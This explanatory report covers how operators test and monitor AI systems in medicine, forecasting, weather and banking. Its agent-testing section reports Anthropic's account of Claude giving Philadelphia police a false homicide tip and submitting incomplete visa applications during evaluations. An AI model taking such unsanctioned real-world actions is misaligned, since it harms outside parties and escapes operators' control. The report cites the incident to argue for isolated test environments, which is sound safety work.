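A written case usually gives the model all the relevant facts at once, but a doctor has to find them by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft simulated this process to test its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. One member, for example, keeps a list of likely diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) describes an early version of the study, which used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. For each case, MAI-DxO was given two or three sentences about the patient and then chose what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis.

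A second language model had the full case and revealed a finding only if MAI-DxO requested it. At first it answered "not available" when the published case didn't include a test, but this hinted that the test wouldn't help with the diagnosis. The researchers therefore had it invent a result consistent with the rest of the case. Because this model had access to the diagnosis and could have revealed it, doctors reviewed 508 of its replies. They flagged eight as possible problems but judged that none had revealed the diagnosis.

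Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026 and announced them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. Banning references would therefore have exaggerated the system's lead. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

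The doctors worked alone, and those in the early version were all generalists. In practice, they would refer many of the difficult cases to specialists, whom the study didn't test. The results show that MAI-DxO is much better than a lone generalist at these simulated cases, but they don't show how it compares with a hospital team.

Memorization probably doesn't explain the early results. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 latest cases while they developed MAI-DxO, and most of these were published after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on them as on the older cases. Models trained since then may have been trained on these cases, so anyone who repeats the test needs newer cases.

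The difficult cases included no healthy patients, so they couldn't be used to measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses disease in healthy people. The simulation also leaves out much of what makes diagnosis hard on a ward. The simulated patient answers in precise clinical language, test results arrive at once, and nobody gets worse while waiting. The researchers estimated the price of each test, but not the pain or danger it might cause. They also tested the system on its own. In a clinic, somebody would have to be persuaded to follow its advice, and clinicians at Penda often didn't follow advice that experts judged to be safe.

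Simulation lets an operator test a system on rare and dangerous cases without risk to patients, and the operator could build similar tests from its own records. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those doctors make independently.

### Forecasting real events

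Testers can also ask a model about events that haven't happened yet, so that it can't answer from memory. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI systems with professional forecasters in this way. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best AI systems. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

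| Season | AI team's score against the professionals (0 = equal) |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, since variation between questions could hide a modest difference. But the professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons and in neither of the last two. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute also found AI systems statistically level with skilled forecasters in July 2026, on a different set of questions. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete. An operator that relied on a test from mid-2025 would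 now badly underestimate these systems.

The choice of systems still matters. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

Tournament questions are easier to score than most decisions at work because they have a deadline and a clear answer, and a forecast rarely affects the event. A hospital could borrow the method by having its doctors and the model separately forecast which patients will get worse, but it would have to allow for treatments that prevent the deterioration. This would test only the model's probabilities, not its advice.

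### Using a model as the grader

An operator can check a forecast against what happened, but someone has to grade written advice. That takes experts a long time, so many researchers have another language model do the grading. An operator can do the same if it first has experts grade a random sample of the advice without seeing the model's grades, and then compares the two sets of grades.

Nori and colleagues used OpenAI's model o3 to score how closely each diagnosis matched the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counted as correct and meant that any difference would hardly affect the patient's treatment. Doctors also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with o3 on five. In four of those, they thought o3 had been too strict.

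Business advice has no published answer to compare it with, and the grading in Ozturk Birim and colleagues' study was less reliable. Sixteen managers and Claude graded advice on ten scenarios. Claude's grades ranked the answers similarly to the managers' average grades (the rank correlation was 0.715, where 1 means the same order). But Claude's average grade was 3.53 out of 5, while the managers' was 4.58. If a company had required an average of 4, the same advice would have failed with Claude as the grader and passed with the managers. Such a grader can help compare two systems, but its scores need adjusting before a company compares them with a pass mark.

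The managers also disagreed with one another, with an average correlation of only 0.158 between two managers' grades. The paper contrasts this with Claude's correlation of 0.715 with the average of all 16 managers' grades. That comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because averaging removes much of the random disagreement. A calculation suggests that a typical manager's grades would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the others. Claude still does better, but an operator whose experts disagree this much should first settle what counts as good advice.

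A grader can also share the errors of the model it is grading, since different models often make the same mistakes. The sample that experts check should therefore include many answers that the grader passed.

### Repeating the tests after an update

A change of model can affect the results more than anything the operator does. With the same simple instructions, GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3% of Nori and colleagues' cases correctly and o3 diagnosed 78.6%. Adding the panel of doctors to o3 raised this to only 81.9%, though it also made diagnostic testing much cheaper. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), says that in the *Science* paper's data, too, much of the improvement came from better underlying models. Nori and colleagues argue that MAI-DxO saves hospitals from having to keep up with each new model because it works with many of them. But a hospital that changes models still needs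 to test the new model with MAI-DxO.

The operator should use one fixed version of the model and record its instructions, settings and the documents it can consult, because a change to any of these can alter the advice. After an update, the operator repeats the tests and compares the results case by case. Suppose the old version was right for 92 of 100 patients and the new one is right for 94. The update may have corrected seven errors and introduced five. If the corrected errors were needless visits and the new ones are missed emergencies, a hospital that considers a missed emergency nine times as bad as a needless visit would judge the update harmful, since it removes 7 units of harm and adds 45.

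Each version needs several runs per case. In the earlier example, the advice on about six patients would differ between two single runs of the same version, and this could easily be mistaken for the effect of an update. Adding new cases each time also helps, because staff may have adjusted the instructions to suit the old ones.

### Testing agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a hospital's ordering system. Bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it, but an agent may act before anyone reads its final answer. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that the potential harm grows with the agent's access and the stakes of the task.

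Suppose a hospital asks an agent to arrange a patient's discharge, and the agent produces a perfect summary. In the process, it may have cancelled another patient's scan to free up a porter, or prescribed a drug without checking for allergies and avoided harm only by luck. A test of the summary alone would pass the agent in both cases.

MAI-DxO's results show that similar accuracy can come at very different costs. On its own, o3 ordered tests costing an average of $7,850 per case and was right 78.6% of the time. With the panel of doctors and a budget, it spent about $2,400 per case and was right 79.9% of the time. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel first asked the patient about hand sanitiser, then confirmed the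 right diagnosis for $795.

The operator tests the sequence of actions by logging each one and comparing it with rules written in advance. The rules might require the discharge agent to check allergies before prescribing anything, and forbid it from changing another patient's bookings. The operator also compares the hospital's records before and after the task to find any changes the agent didn't report. Some tests should include a missing record or a tool that fails, to see whether the agent stops and asks for help. Long tasks need particular care because the chance of at least one error grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without an error only about 82% of the time, although it may notice and correct some of its mistakes.

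These tests should take place in a copy of the hospital's systems with invented patients, and the operator has to check that nothing the agent does there can affect the real world. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises Anthropic's report on unintended actions by its model Claude during evaluations and internal use. Claude gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet.

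A hospital could make a similar mistake if one connection in its test copy led to the real pharmacy. Before starting the agent, staff should try to open an outside website, send an email and order a drug from inside the copy, and confirm that none of these requests leaves it. The agent's passwords should work only in the copy. The hospital should record network traffic where the agent can't alter the record, and repeat the checks whenever anyone changes the set-up.

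An isolated copy of the hospital's systems won't reproduce every delay and fault of the real ones. After an agent passes its tests in the copy, the hospital could let it propose actions for real patients, with a person approving each one before it takes effect.

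## How do operators notice that a system in use has got worse?

A system can pass every test before launch and still get worse in use, because the patients, the data or the software change. Researchers use the word "drift" for a change in the cases, the data or the link between data and outcomes that can make a system less accurate. People can also change how they use a system, which can make decisions worse even if the system's accuracy stays the same.

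Suppose a hospital has switched on its ward alert. The table gives an example of each kind of change, the first sign staff could look for, and how soon it would appear.

| What changes | Example | First sign | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cases | A nearby hospital closes and sends over older, sicker patients | Different ages and diagnoses, more patients flagged | Days to weeks |
| The data feed | The laboratory reports a result in new units | Missing or impossible values, a jump in alerts | Minutes to days |
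| The link between data and outcomes | A new treatment helps patients who would once have got worse | Fewer patients get worse than the system predicts | Weeks to months |
| The software | The designer installs an update | Different scores for the same stored records | The same day, if staff rerun the records |
| How people use the outputs | Nurses stop answering alerts at night | Slower responses, fewer visits after alerts | Days to weeks |

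Checks on incoming data are fast because nobody has to wait for an outcome. If a laboratory changes its units, a program that counts impossible values can warn staff the same day. But these checks don't measure accuracy, which a change in the data may or may not affect. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how medical AI performs after development. In one, by Schinkel and colleagues, a model's accuracy stayed stable while the clinical context changed. In another, by Kore and colleagues, the data changed in clinically important ways, but overall accuracy hardly changed.

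Comparing predictions with outcomes is a direct check, but it is often slow. A hospital can learn within a day whether a flagged patient got worse, though a doctor may not review the record for weeks. A bank may wait a year or more to find out whether a borrower repays. Outcomes can also mislead, because staff who act on an alert may prevent the predicted event.

Whether operators notice a decline also depends on what they measure. El Arab and colleagues describe a study by Chi and colleagues in which calibration got worse while discrimination stayed fairly stable. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC, which measures discrimination, would have missed the problem. Rohren and colleagues found that the number of false positives varied by scanner manufacturer, a difference that an average over all scanners could hide.

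### Control charts and cumulative sums

A monthly count of true alerts varies by chance, so the hospital needs a way to tell a real fall from an unlucky month. A control chart plots the count over time, with limits that the count should rarely cross if nothing has changed. Suppose a ward gets 100 alerts a month, of which 20 are true on average. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies, is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 4. Operators often set the limits three standard deviations from the average, which makes the lower limit 20 − 3 × 4 = 8.

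If something goes wrong and the average falls to 12 true alerts a month, the count has only about an 8% chance of dropping below 8 in any one month. The chart would therefore take about 13 months on average to signal the problem. During that time, staff would answer about 100 more false alerts than usual.

A cumulative sum usually gives a signal sooner because it adds up small shortfalls from month to month. The hospital picks a value halfway between the normal count of true alerts and the lower count it wants to detect. Here the counts are 20 and 12, so the value is 16. Each month, the hospital subtracts the number of true alerts from 16 and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets go below zero. A normal month with 20 true alerts lowers the total by up to four. After the count falls to 12, the total rises by about four a month.

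Suppose the total is zero and the next three months bring 13, 11 and 14 true alerts. The total rises to 3, then 8, then 10. If the hospital has set its limit at 10, it gets a signal in the third month. The control chart would have given no signal, because no month was below 8.

Lower limits give faster signals but more false alarms. These averages assume that alerts are independent of one another and that the change happens when the running total is at zero:

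| Signal | Average time to detect a fall to 12 | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 8 true alerts in a month | 13 months | 300 years |
| Fewer than 12 true alerts in a month | 2.2 months | 6.6 years |
| Running total reaches 10 | 3.1 months | About 80 years |
| Running total reaches 5 | 1.8 months | 4.6 years |

Cutting the limit for the running total from 10 to 5 reveals a decline about six weeks sooner but makes false alarms about 17 times as common. With a limit of 5, one total gives a false alarm every 4.6 years, so a hospital that kept 30 such totals for different wards, groups of patients and systems would get six or seven a year. With a limit of 10, it would get one every two or three years. Real alerts also vary more than the calculation assumes, for example because of flu in winter, so false alarms would be more frequent than in the table.

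A control chart can also fail to detect a decline in a small group. If only ten of the monthly alerts are for patients under 40, about two should be true. The lower three-sigma limit for that group is below zero, so the chart could never signal a drop, even if every alert were false. The hospital could use a cumulative sum for this group or count its alerts over a longer period.

None of these methods shows why a measure has fallen, so someone has to investigate. Fewer true alerts could mean that the system has become less accurate, that fewer patients are getting worse, or that doctors are treating flagged patients sooner.

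### Hurricane forecasts as a favourable case

The US National Hurricane Center can check its forecasts more easily than a hospital can. It forecasts each storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead, so it can soon compare each forecast with what happened. The forecast doesn't affect the storm, and every storm has an outcome however people respond.

*National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Center scores its forecasts after each season. Forecasters issue an official forecast every six hours, and the Center later compares each one with its best reconstruction of the storm's path, based on all the available evidence. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the reconstructed one. The Center scores models on the same set of forecasts, so a model can't get a better score just because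 it has no forecasts for the difficult storms.

In 2025, the Center used AI models in its live work for the first time, including one from Google DeepMind. The table shows average track errors in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is about 1.85 km) for the official forecasts and the DeepMind model.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
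|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's lead at the shorter times in the Atlantic as slight, but its errors there were 15% to 18% smaller between 24 and 72 hours ahead. Its disadvantage at 120 hours is weak evidence because it comes from 59 forecasts, many for the same few storms. The official wind speed forecasts were about as good as DeepMind's in the Atlantic and better in the eastern Pacific.

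DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. As of September 6, its track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific had been up to 30% more accurate than the official ones at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that its track forecasts were still ahead in mid-October. These figures are preliminary, and the Atlantic had only ten named storms and one hurricane in 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The Pacific was much busier, so combining storms from both oceans gives a larger sample.

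Local 10 explains that the official forecasters accept slightly larger errors to keep their forecasts from jumping around every few hours, since officials may have to order an evacuation based on them. This is therefore not clearly another case of people with AI doing worse than the AI alone, even though the forecasters can consult DeepMind's output along with many other models. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts shifted erratically at first. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The Center therefore measures how much forecasts change from one to the next as well as how accurate they are.

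### Telling a worse system from a harder season

A rise in errors doesn't always mean that forecasters or models have got worse. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average error in official wind-speed forecasts two days ahead was 13.7 knots, compared with 10.0 over the previous five years. To see whether the storms had been harder to predict, the Center compared its forecasts with a simple statistical model based on how past storms behaved and what the current storm was doing. The Center calculates skill as the percentage by which a forecast reduces the simple model's error:

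skill = 100 × (simple model's error − forecast's error) / simple model's error.

The simple model's error had also risen, from 16.5 to 23.1 knots. Skill was therefore 100 × (23.1 − 13.7) / 23.1, or 41%, compared with 39% over the previous five years. The forecasts were no worse relative to the difficulty of the season. An unusually large share of them had involved rapidly strengthening storms, which are hard to predict.

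A hospital could copy this method by calculating a simple score in the background, perhaps from age and breathing rate. If the score and the AI system both start to predict less well, the patients may have become harder to predict. If only the AI system does, the fault is more likely to be in the system or in data that only it uses.

The Center also has targets that it cannot adjust after seeing the results. For Atlantic forecasts two days ahead, the 2025 targets were an average error of 52 nautical miles for track and 10 knots for wind speed. It narrowly missed the track target, with an average error of 53.4 nautical miles, and missed the wind speed target by a wide margin, with 13.7 knots. The comparison with the simple model helps explain the wind speed miss.

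A system can be good at one task and bad at another. Local 10 reports that the European weather centre's AI model showed promise in predicting storm tracks in 2025, but predicted wind speed less accurately than a forecast based only on past averages because it greatly underestimated strong storms. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that cut the wind-speed error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 storms. The correction applied only to the model's single forecast, so Local 10 advised continued caution with the sets of many forecasts that professionals prefer.

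Results from a single storm can also be misleading. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the Center doesn't like to judge a new model by one success or failure. He has since founded HurriLab, which scored the models within a week of Hurricane Isaias reaching Florida in October 2026. Lowry reports that, three days ahead, DeepMind had predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while two sets of traditional forecasts were at least a day late. The season's averages are better evidence of the model's reliability than one impressive forecast.

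Even at the National Hurricane Center (NHC), the final scores take time. The *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) gave preliminary results as the hurricane season was ending, and the full report followed in March 2026.

### What hospitals know about their own systems

Hospitals rarely have such clear outcomes. Doctors may disagree about whether a patient had sepsis, a patient who goes home may get worse elsewhere, and treatment changes the outcome.

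There is little published evidence on how hospitals deal with this. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 1,214 records, including duplicates, but only 18 studies met their criteria. Few of those followed a system in live use. The others included silent trials, simulations of monitoring methods and studies of how hospitals organise oversight. Most of the 18 came from rich countries, and a large share were about radiology. None was a trial comparing the effects of different ways of monitoring on patients. The review left out hospitals' internal reports and documents from designers and regulators, so hospitals may do more monitoring than it found.

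The live studies show that useful monitoring covers more than accuracy. Cook and colleagues tracked how often staff used a system, whether images reached it, technical failures and users' comments. Some images never arrived, which a monthly accuracy figure would not have shown. The operators responded to problems by changing the rules for sending images and replacing a model.

Surveys suggest that monitoring is common. The American Hospital Association (2026) asks US hospitals each year what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on local data. In 2024, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI in their electronic records reported some evaluation or monitoring after a model's introduction (58% for most or all of their models, and about 20% for only some or a few). Another 18% didn't know, and hardly any said they did none. Only about half of the hospitals replied, and those that monitor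 their systems may have been more willing to answer.

A hospital can also answer "yes" after very little checking. The Association's 2026 form asks about "evaluation or monitoring of accuracy, bias or impact" on data from the hospital or its health system. A hospital could truthfully say yes if an analyst had checked a model's accuracy only once, a month after launch, or if only another hospital in the same group had done the check. The Association doesn't ask how often hospitals repeat their checks, what result they would treat as a problem or whether they have ever suspended a system.

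The reported rates also depend heavily on how researchers count the answers. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of hospitals using such models in 2023 had checked their accuracy locally. Including hospitals that had checked only some or a few of their models raises the figure to about 80%. In 2024, 62% of hospitals in larger groups monitored most or all of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. The 2026 form has a separate question about generative AI, which is harder to monitor because nobody can simply count right and wrong answers.

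One hospital may never see enough of a rare failure to recognise it. ECRI, a US non-profit organisation that works on patient safety, has long collected reports of problems with medical devices, and by August 2026 it had extended its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). If three hospitals each report one strange dose recommendation from the same system, ECRI may spot a fault that each of them would have dismissed as a one-off. But staff can report only the errors they notice, and the reports don't show how often the system was right, so they can't show how common a problem is.

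ECRI also has a contract from the US Food and Drug Administration to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. Its president, Marcus Schabacker, announced this in November 2026 and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable (*ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, Health Data Management, 2026). If hospitals all used the same measure, they could tell whether a drop in performance was local or had affected every hospital after an update.

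### Deciding in advance what to do

A signal is useful only if someone acts on it. Schabacker advised hospitals to decide, before they introduce a system, who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management points out that someone must be responsible for each of three decisions: overriding the system in an urgent case, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back. A nurse who sees the alert fail on every patient at two in the morning shouldn't have to wait for a committee.

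The hospital should write down its monitoring plan before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad month. For the invented ward with 100 alerts a month, it might look like this:

| Question | What the hospital decides |
|---|---|
| What will it measure? | Missing data and alerts daily, response times weekly, true alerts and a sample of unflagged patients monthly |
| For which groups? | Each ward, and patients under and over 65 |
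| What counts as a signal? | A running total of 5 starts an investigation, and 10 brings a decision on suspension within two days |
| Who investigates? | A named doctor and a data analyst |
| Who can suspend the system? | The senior nurse on duty for one ward, the medical director for the whole hospital |
| What replaces it? | The score that nurses calculated by hand before the system arrived |
| What permits its return? | A known cause, a correction and a successful silent trial |

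The plan should also include regular audits of how accurately people check the system's advice. The hospital should repeat its tests after every update, even if no limit has been crossed. To catch unannounced updates, it can run the same 200 stored records through the system every night. If the system normally gives the same score for the same data, any difference means that something has changed.

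The running total can show that something has probably changed, but that alone doesn't justify switching the system off. The decision also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the hospital accepts up to nine needless visits for each patient it reaches in time. If 12 of 100 alerts are true, it would accept up to 108 needless visits, and there are only 88. The alerts are worse than before but still better than none. If fewer than ten were true, they would do more harm than good by the hospital's standard. If a data feed breaks, however, it makes sense to suspend the system at once, because nobody knows how reliable the next score will be.

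Before suspending the weakened system, the hospital should compare it with its replacement, which may miss patients the weakened system would have flagged. If nurses haven't calculated the old score by hand for three years, they may be slow or make mistakes. Regular drills, in which one ward works without the alert for a shift, would keep them in practice and show whether the fallback plan works.

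Before switching the alert back on, the hospital needs evidence that the correction worked. It could run the system silently until it has produced 200 alerts, which would take about two months, and require at least 32 of them (16%) to be true. If 20% of alerts were true in the original silent trial, a fully recovered system would pass about 94% of the time, and one still at 12% would pass about 6% of the time. With 50 alerts and the same 16% requirement, a system still at 12% would pass about one time in four.

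Results with the alerts hidden should be compared with the original silent trial, not with the months when staff could see the alerts. More alerts turn out to be true when nobody acts on them, so compared with those months, the system could appear to have recovered simply because its alerts were hidden.

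## How much evidence is enough?

How much evidence an operator needs depends on how much harm an error can do, whether the harm can be undone, how likely a person is to catch the error first, and what the system replaces. Two hundred silent alerts may be enough to bring back a ward alert, because a doctor examines every patient it flags before anyone is treated. They would be far too few for a system that set drug doses by itself.

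A bank that wrongly blocks a payment can release it the next day, but it may never recover money it has sent to a fraudster. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, applies this idea to AI in a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) points out that a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

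How much evidence an operator needs about a system depends partly on how many of its errors reviewers catch. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases. If reviewers judge each case before seeing the system's advice and catch 80 of the errors, the other 20 do harm. If they see the advice first and catch only 30, 70 do harm, and the operator needs either better evidence about the system or better reviewers.

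How much evidence is enough depends partly on what the system replaces. A hospital that has always read X-rays in order of arrival loses little by trying an imperfect system for putting urgent ones first. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI replaced a second radiologist for most women, so the researchers had to show that this didn't lead to many more missed cancers.

An operator also needs less evidence if it limits what the system can do. If a bank lets an agent issue up to 200 fee refunds a day, each for no more than $50, the agent can't cost the bank more than $10,000 a day. This works only if separate software enforces the limits.

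### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What a good result supports | What the operator still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's tests | The system can work on the designer's cases | Whether it works on the operator's cases |
| Back-test on local records | It would have done well on past local cases | Whether live data reach it intact |
| Silent trial | It works on live local cases, with a known number of alerts | How staff will respond |
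| Reader study | Professionals judge test cases better with it | Whether they do so in everyday work |
| Randomised trial in live work | It improved the decisions or outcomes that the trial measured | Whether this holds elsewhere or after an update |
| Monitoring in use | It performs about as well as it did at launch | Whether the system caused the results |

Evidence from lower in the table doesn't replace the rest. No trial elsewhere would have revealed that the Toronto hospital's kidney images were arriving in the wrong format. A hospital that adopts a tool supported by an excellent randomised trial still needs to run its own silent trial, though it may not need to repeat the randomised one.

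### How US banks validate models

Banks have validated models for decades because a bad estimate of who will repay can ruin them. The main US guidance was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The revised guidance keeps the three parts of validation from the older document.

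Conceptual soundness means that the model's design, data and assumptions make sense for its purpose. If the bank built the model on loans from years when interest rates were near zero, a reviewer should ask why it would work when rates are 6%. When a model's theory is hard to assess, the agencies suggest measuring how interpretable the model is or comparing it with other models.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank may have to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

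A model can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a model that assumes house prices will keep rising may predict defaults well for ten years. Outcomes analysis would reveal no problem until prices fell, but a reviewer who examined the model's assumptions could object from the start.

The agencies let each bank decide how much validation a model needs. They advise basing the decision on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its outputs affect the business (judged, for example, by the size of the loan portfolio). For a model that matters little, a bank may only need to list it, monitor it and watch for signs that it has become more important. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use one before validation if it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as a cap on how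 much it uses the model.

### Effective challenge

Both documents also call for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. Under SR 26-2, these people need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to make changes happen, so neither technical skill nor seniority is enough on its own.

A bank can't leave this to the people who use the model because, according to the 2011 guidance, they tend to question results that hurt them and accept results that help them. A lending team whose bonuses depend on the number of loans it makes has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many.

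In 2012, traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. That January, while the traders' unit was over its risk limit, the bank approved a new model that roughly halved the unit's reported risk. Staff ran the model by copying and pasting between spreadsheets, and one formula understated the risk because it divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. The bank lost more than $6 billion on the trades and paid $920 million in fines. It had approved the model nine months after SR 11-7 was issued, so having the right guidance didn't ensure that anyone would stop it.

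### What SR 26-2 leaves out

Many banks buy their models, and a vendor (the designer, in this report's terms) may refuse to reveal its code, data or methods. The agencies say the same principles still apply. The bank, or an outside party it hires, should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance. It should then compare the model's outputs with outcomes and monitor the model as the bank would one of its own. If the vendor has customised the model, the bank should document and justify the changes. The old guidance also called for contingency plans in case a vendor's product became unavailable. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two documents, notes that the new guidance doesn't explicitly require them.

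The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. No bank has to follow it, and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that it becomes unsafe.

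A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications but not a language model that reads the same applications and recommends a decision. The agencies tell banks to rely on their general risk management for the language model. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, that the agencies also planned to ask for information on how banks use such AI.

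### Arguments for and against flexible guidance

Supporters of the change say that banks and examiners had turned the old guidance into rigid rules. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that industry feedback and comments from the OCC suggested this was a particular problem at small community banks. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, and a small bank could spend a lot of money re-examining a model that had hardly changed. The head of the American Bankers Association called the updates "necessary, practical and actionable" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, describes the old guidance as a defence against bad models and the new one as recognising the risk of not using models at all.

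Critics worry about what the agencies removed. Orrick lists deleted passages that covered back-testing, early-warning measures, checking computer code and analysing overrides in detail. The agencies used to discuss separate reporting lines and pay at length, but now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank is organised. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that SR 11-7 didn't suit language models but objects to removing a framework without replacing it. When several AI agents work in sequence, each uses the previous one's output, so one error can spread through the whole process. The author expects examiners to keep asking how banks test these systems, whatever the guidance covers.

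State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to agentic AI from the federal agencies (Pape (2026), *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have AI questions, documents and risk tiers that their examiners may use (Pape (2026), *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

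The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with its framework for examiners, which is aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. Following a presidential order, the OCC uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors a bank might consider, including the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed and how much the system does on its own. How often a bank tests a system, and how independent the testers are, may depend on how fast the system changes and whether it gives different answers to the same question. This framework creates no enforceable standards either.

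The supporters have the better argument on the timing of reviews. Once a year is too often for a model that never changes and too rare for one updated every month, so it makes more sense to review a model when something changes. The weaker language on independence is harder to defend. The people who built a model are poorly placed to notice what they overlooked, and a small bank that can't afford a separate validation team can still pay an outsider to examine its few important models.

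### What medical reporting standards require

Medicine has tried to raise the quality of evidence partly through reporting standards, which are checklists of what researchers should disclose when they publish a study. Three of them cover different stages of testing an AI system:

| Standard | Kind of study | Examples of what researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Developing or testing a prediction model | Where the data came from, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing data, how well the model performed |
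| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use with real patients | Who used the system, how far they followed its advice, errors and harms, any changes to the system during the study |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trial | The version of the system, the data it needs, how staff used its outputs, an analysis of its errors |

These details help an operator judge whether a result applies to its own patients. For example, if the result came from specialists with ten years' experience using version 2.1, a hospital that plans to give version 3 to trainees knows to be careful.

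A study can follow a reporting checklist perfectly and still find that the system is useless. Michigan's 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model, for example, described its methods clearly, but the model did poorly. A designer who says that its study "complies with TRIPOD+AI" has told the hospital only that the study is well described.

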